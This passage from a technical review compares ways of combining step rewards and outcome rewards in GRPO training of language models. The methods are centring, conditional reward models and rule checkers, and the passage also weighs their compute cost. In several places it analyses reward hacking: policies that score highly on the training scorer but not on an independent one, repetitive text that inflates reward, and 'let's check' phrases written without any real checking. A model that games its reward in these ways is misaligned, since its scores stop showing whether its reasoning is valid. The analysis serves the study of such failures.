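The preprint plots the step reward and the answer reward together as evidence against hacking, but the plot covers hard problems on which the answer reward stays near zero. A check with a second neural scorer, not used in training, is more informative. Rewarding the product of step scores gave 0.51 on the training scorer and 0.03 on the second, while *VeriGate* gave 0.20 and 0.14. The second scorer is partly independent, though it could share some of the first one's biases. The two policies answered almost equally few of these problems correctly (1.7% and 1.6%), so *VeriGate*'s higher score on the second scorer did not come with better answers.

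### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the step scores of wrong answers but remove their average. Their formula is

A = (outcome advantage) + λs̃,

where s̃ = s for a right answer, and s̃ = s − (average s of the wrong answers in the group) for a wrong one. In the group of four, the wrong answers average 0.5, so the slipped trace has s̃ = +0.3 and the failed one −0.3. With λ = 0.5, their advantages are −0.85 and −1.15. The slipped trace is still discouraged, but less than the failed one.

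GRPO normalises the outcome rewards before the step term is added, so λ keeps its effect in every group. If all four answers are wrong, the advantages are +0.15 and −0.15, compared with +1 and −1 when the step term is added before normalisation. In one of the preprint's examples, a wrong but fluent solution has a step score of 0.736 in a group where wrong answers average 0.643, and subtracting that average reduces its bonus to 0.093λ.

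Centring changes the expected update, although the preprint argues that it only reduces noise. The identity behind that argument holds for an average over all responses, but not for one over wrong responses alone. In that case, the term that centring removes pushes the policy towards wrong answers in general, and removing this push is probably the main reason centring helps.

In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on difficult MATH problems with eight responses per problem. A neural scorer rated the steps, and the trace score also included a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, was 68.4% with outcome-only training, 67.8% with step scores but no centring, and 74.9% with the full method. The full method's average over six benchmarks was 4.9 points higher than that of outcome-only training. This advantage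 did not appear with a 7-billion-parameter model. The method scored higher than one of two outcome-only runs on three benchmarks and lower on three, and the averages were nearly equal (42.1% and 42.6%).

The main evidence that centring the step scores reduces hacking comes from a comparison with training on uncentred scores. Without centring, accuracy fell on most benchmarks and answers became longer on several. Test accuracy does not depend on the step scorer, so the drop is good evidence that uncentred scores misled training. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did not independently measure whether the steps became more valid.

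### Training the scorer to predict the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect steps to answers earlier, when they train the scorer. Their conditional reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t takes the solution into a state from which it can no longer succeed, given that no earlier step did. The step reward and the total for a trace with T steps are

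r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

r(1) + … + r(T) = log[(1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(T))] = log S,

where S is the estimated probability that the trace ends in the right answer. For two steps with h = 0.1 and h = 0.2, S is 0.72 and the total reward is −0.33.

The scorer learns from solutions with known answers. If the answer is right, training pushes S towards 1. If it is wrong, training pushes S towards 0 and raises h at the step labelled as the first mistake. Training therefore treats a lucky trace as flawless, including the crate solution whose two errors cancel. A perfect version of this scorer would reproduce the outcome-only row of the table. The last row instead assumes that S equals the step score. The slipped trace then earns as much reward as the sound one, because nothing checks the answer during reinforcement learning.

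Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. But the rewards over a trace add up to log S, which differs between traces, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the original goal is preserved. The scorer's estimate becomes the goal instead.

Their results are nevertheless good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks when trained on this reward alone, 43.7% when trained on the outcome reward alone, and 49.7% when trained on both. Much of the 4.9-point gain over outcome-only training comes from eight more correct answers on three small competitions with 100 problems in total. On the three larger benchmarks, the gain was 1.4 points.

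During training, Zhang, Shan and colleagues tracked the reward, response length, repetition and accuracy on MATH-500. With two other neural scorers, the reward rose while the text became highly repetitive and accuracy fell. With the conditional model, accuracy kept improving. Accuracy is an independent measure of the answers, but it is less certain why the conditional model avoided the failure. Its step rewards are all zero or negative, so repetition cannot raise the total, and that alone might have prevented the failure. The researchers also count phrases such as "let's check" as a sign of self-reflection, but a policy can write them without checking anything.

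### Counting the cost

Step rewards can use a lot of computation that these comparisons leave out. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully count the computation their scorer uses. The scorer has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the main policy.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) compared training methods using the same number of tokens. It mainly studied a reward that estimates the chance of success, as Math-Shepherd does. The method cuts each solution at five points, samples continuations from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in the success rate. With four continuations per cut, 91% of all generated tokens went into continuations that the program scored and then discarded. For the same number of tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates, while training with the step reward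 made 50.

After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the step reward scored 1.5 points higher on MATH problems than one trained on outcomes alone. The table shows the difference in accuracy from outcome-only training, in points, at equal compute. The critic is a model that uses little compute and predicts success from the policy's internal activations, so it needs no continuations.

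| Step reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, crediting changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, used as a baseline for the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The time comparison stops when the faster method has used up its tokens, which could disadvantage a reward that takes longer to improve the model. Singh and colleagues therefore also let four variants based on continuations train for as long as outcome-only GRPO. The variants finished between 1.1 and 5.2 points behind it, although the gap for the variant with one continuation per cut could be due to chance. All these experiments used fairly small models and mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the variants were adaptations of published methods.

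Singh and colleagues also found that the GRPO baseline needs tuning. On one small model, choosing training problems of suitable difficulty gained 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, but doubling GRPO's learning rate without selecting problems gained 1.9.

### What applies to rule checkers

Rule checkers generate no extra text, so they avoid the large losses from sampling continuations. In the chess experiments, the checks lengthened each update by only about 3%. Rule checkers can still require reference labels from a large language model or engine analyses, and they can make traces longer when the required format adds text.

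The critic is a closer comparison because it also took little compute. It produced almost no gain, so needing little compute isn't enough to make a step reward worthwhile. A rule checker may do better because its scores can be more accurate than a critic's predictions, but only a comparison at equal training time, with a well-tuned baseline, would show this. Tuning matters because the 2.1-point accuracy gain that Pronesti and colleagues reported on one of their test sets is about as large as the gain from doubling the learning rate.

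The arithmetic of combining scores is the same for any scorer. If step scores count in groups where every final answer is wrong, and GRPO normalises them there, a coding error in a rule checker has as much influence as a bias in a neural scorer, however small the weight on step scores. The accuracy gains from gating, fallback, centring and the conditional model carry over less directly to rule checkers, because the main experiments on all four used neural scorers.

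The best way to combine the two checks may depend on what the rule checker requires. If a trace can earn credit for any true equation, a wrong answer can score highly through padding, and a gate removes that reward. If the checker has a fixed list of required labels, a high-scoring wrong answer is more likely to be a near miss, such as the slipped trace in the Crohn's disease example. A gate would treat that trace like one with every label wrong, while centring would preserve the difference and still discourage the wrong answer in a mixed group. Designers could test this in the chess and logic experiments by training with each method and comparing both the answers and the validity of the steps.
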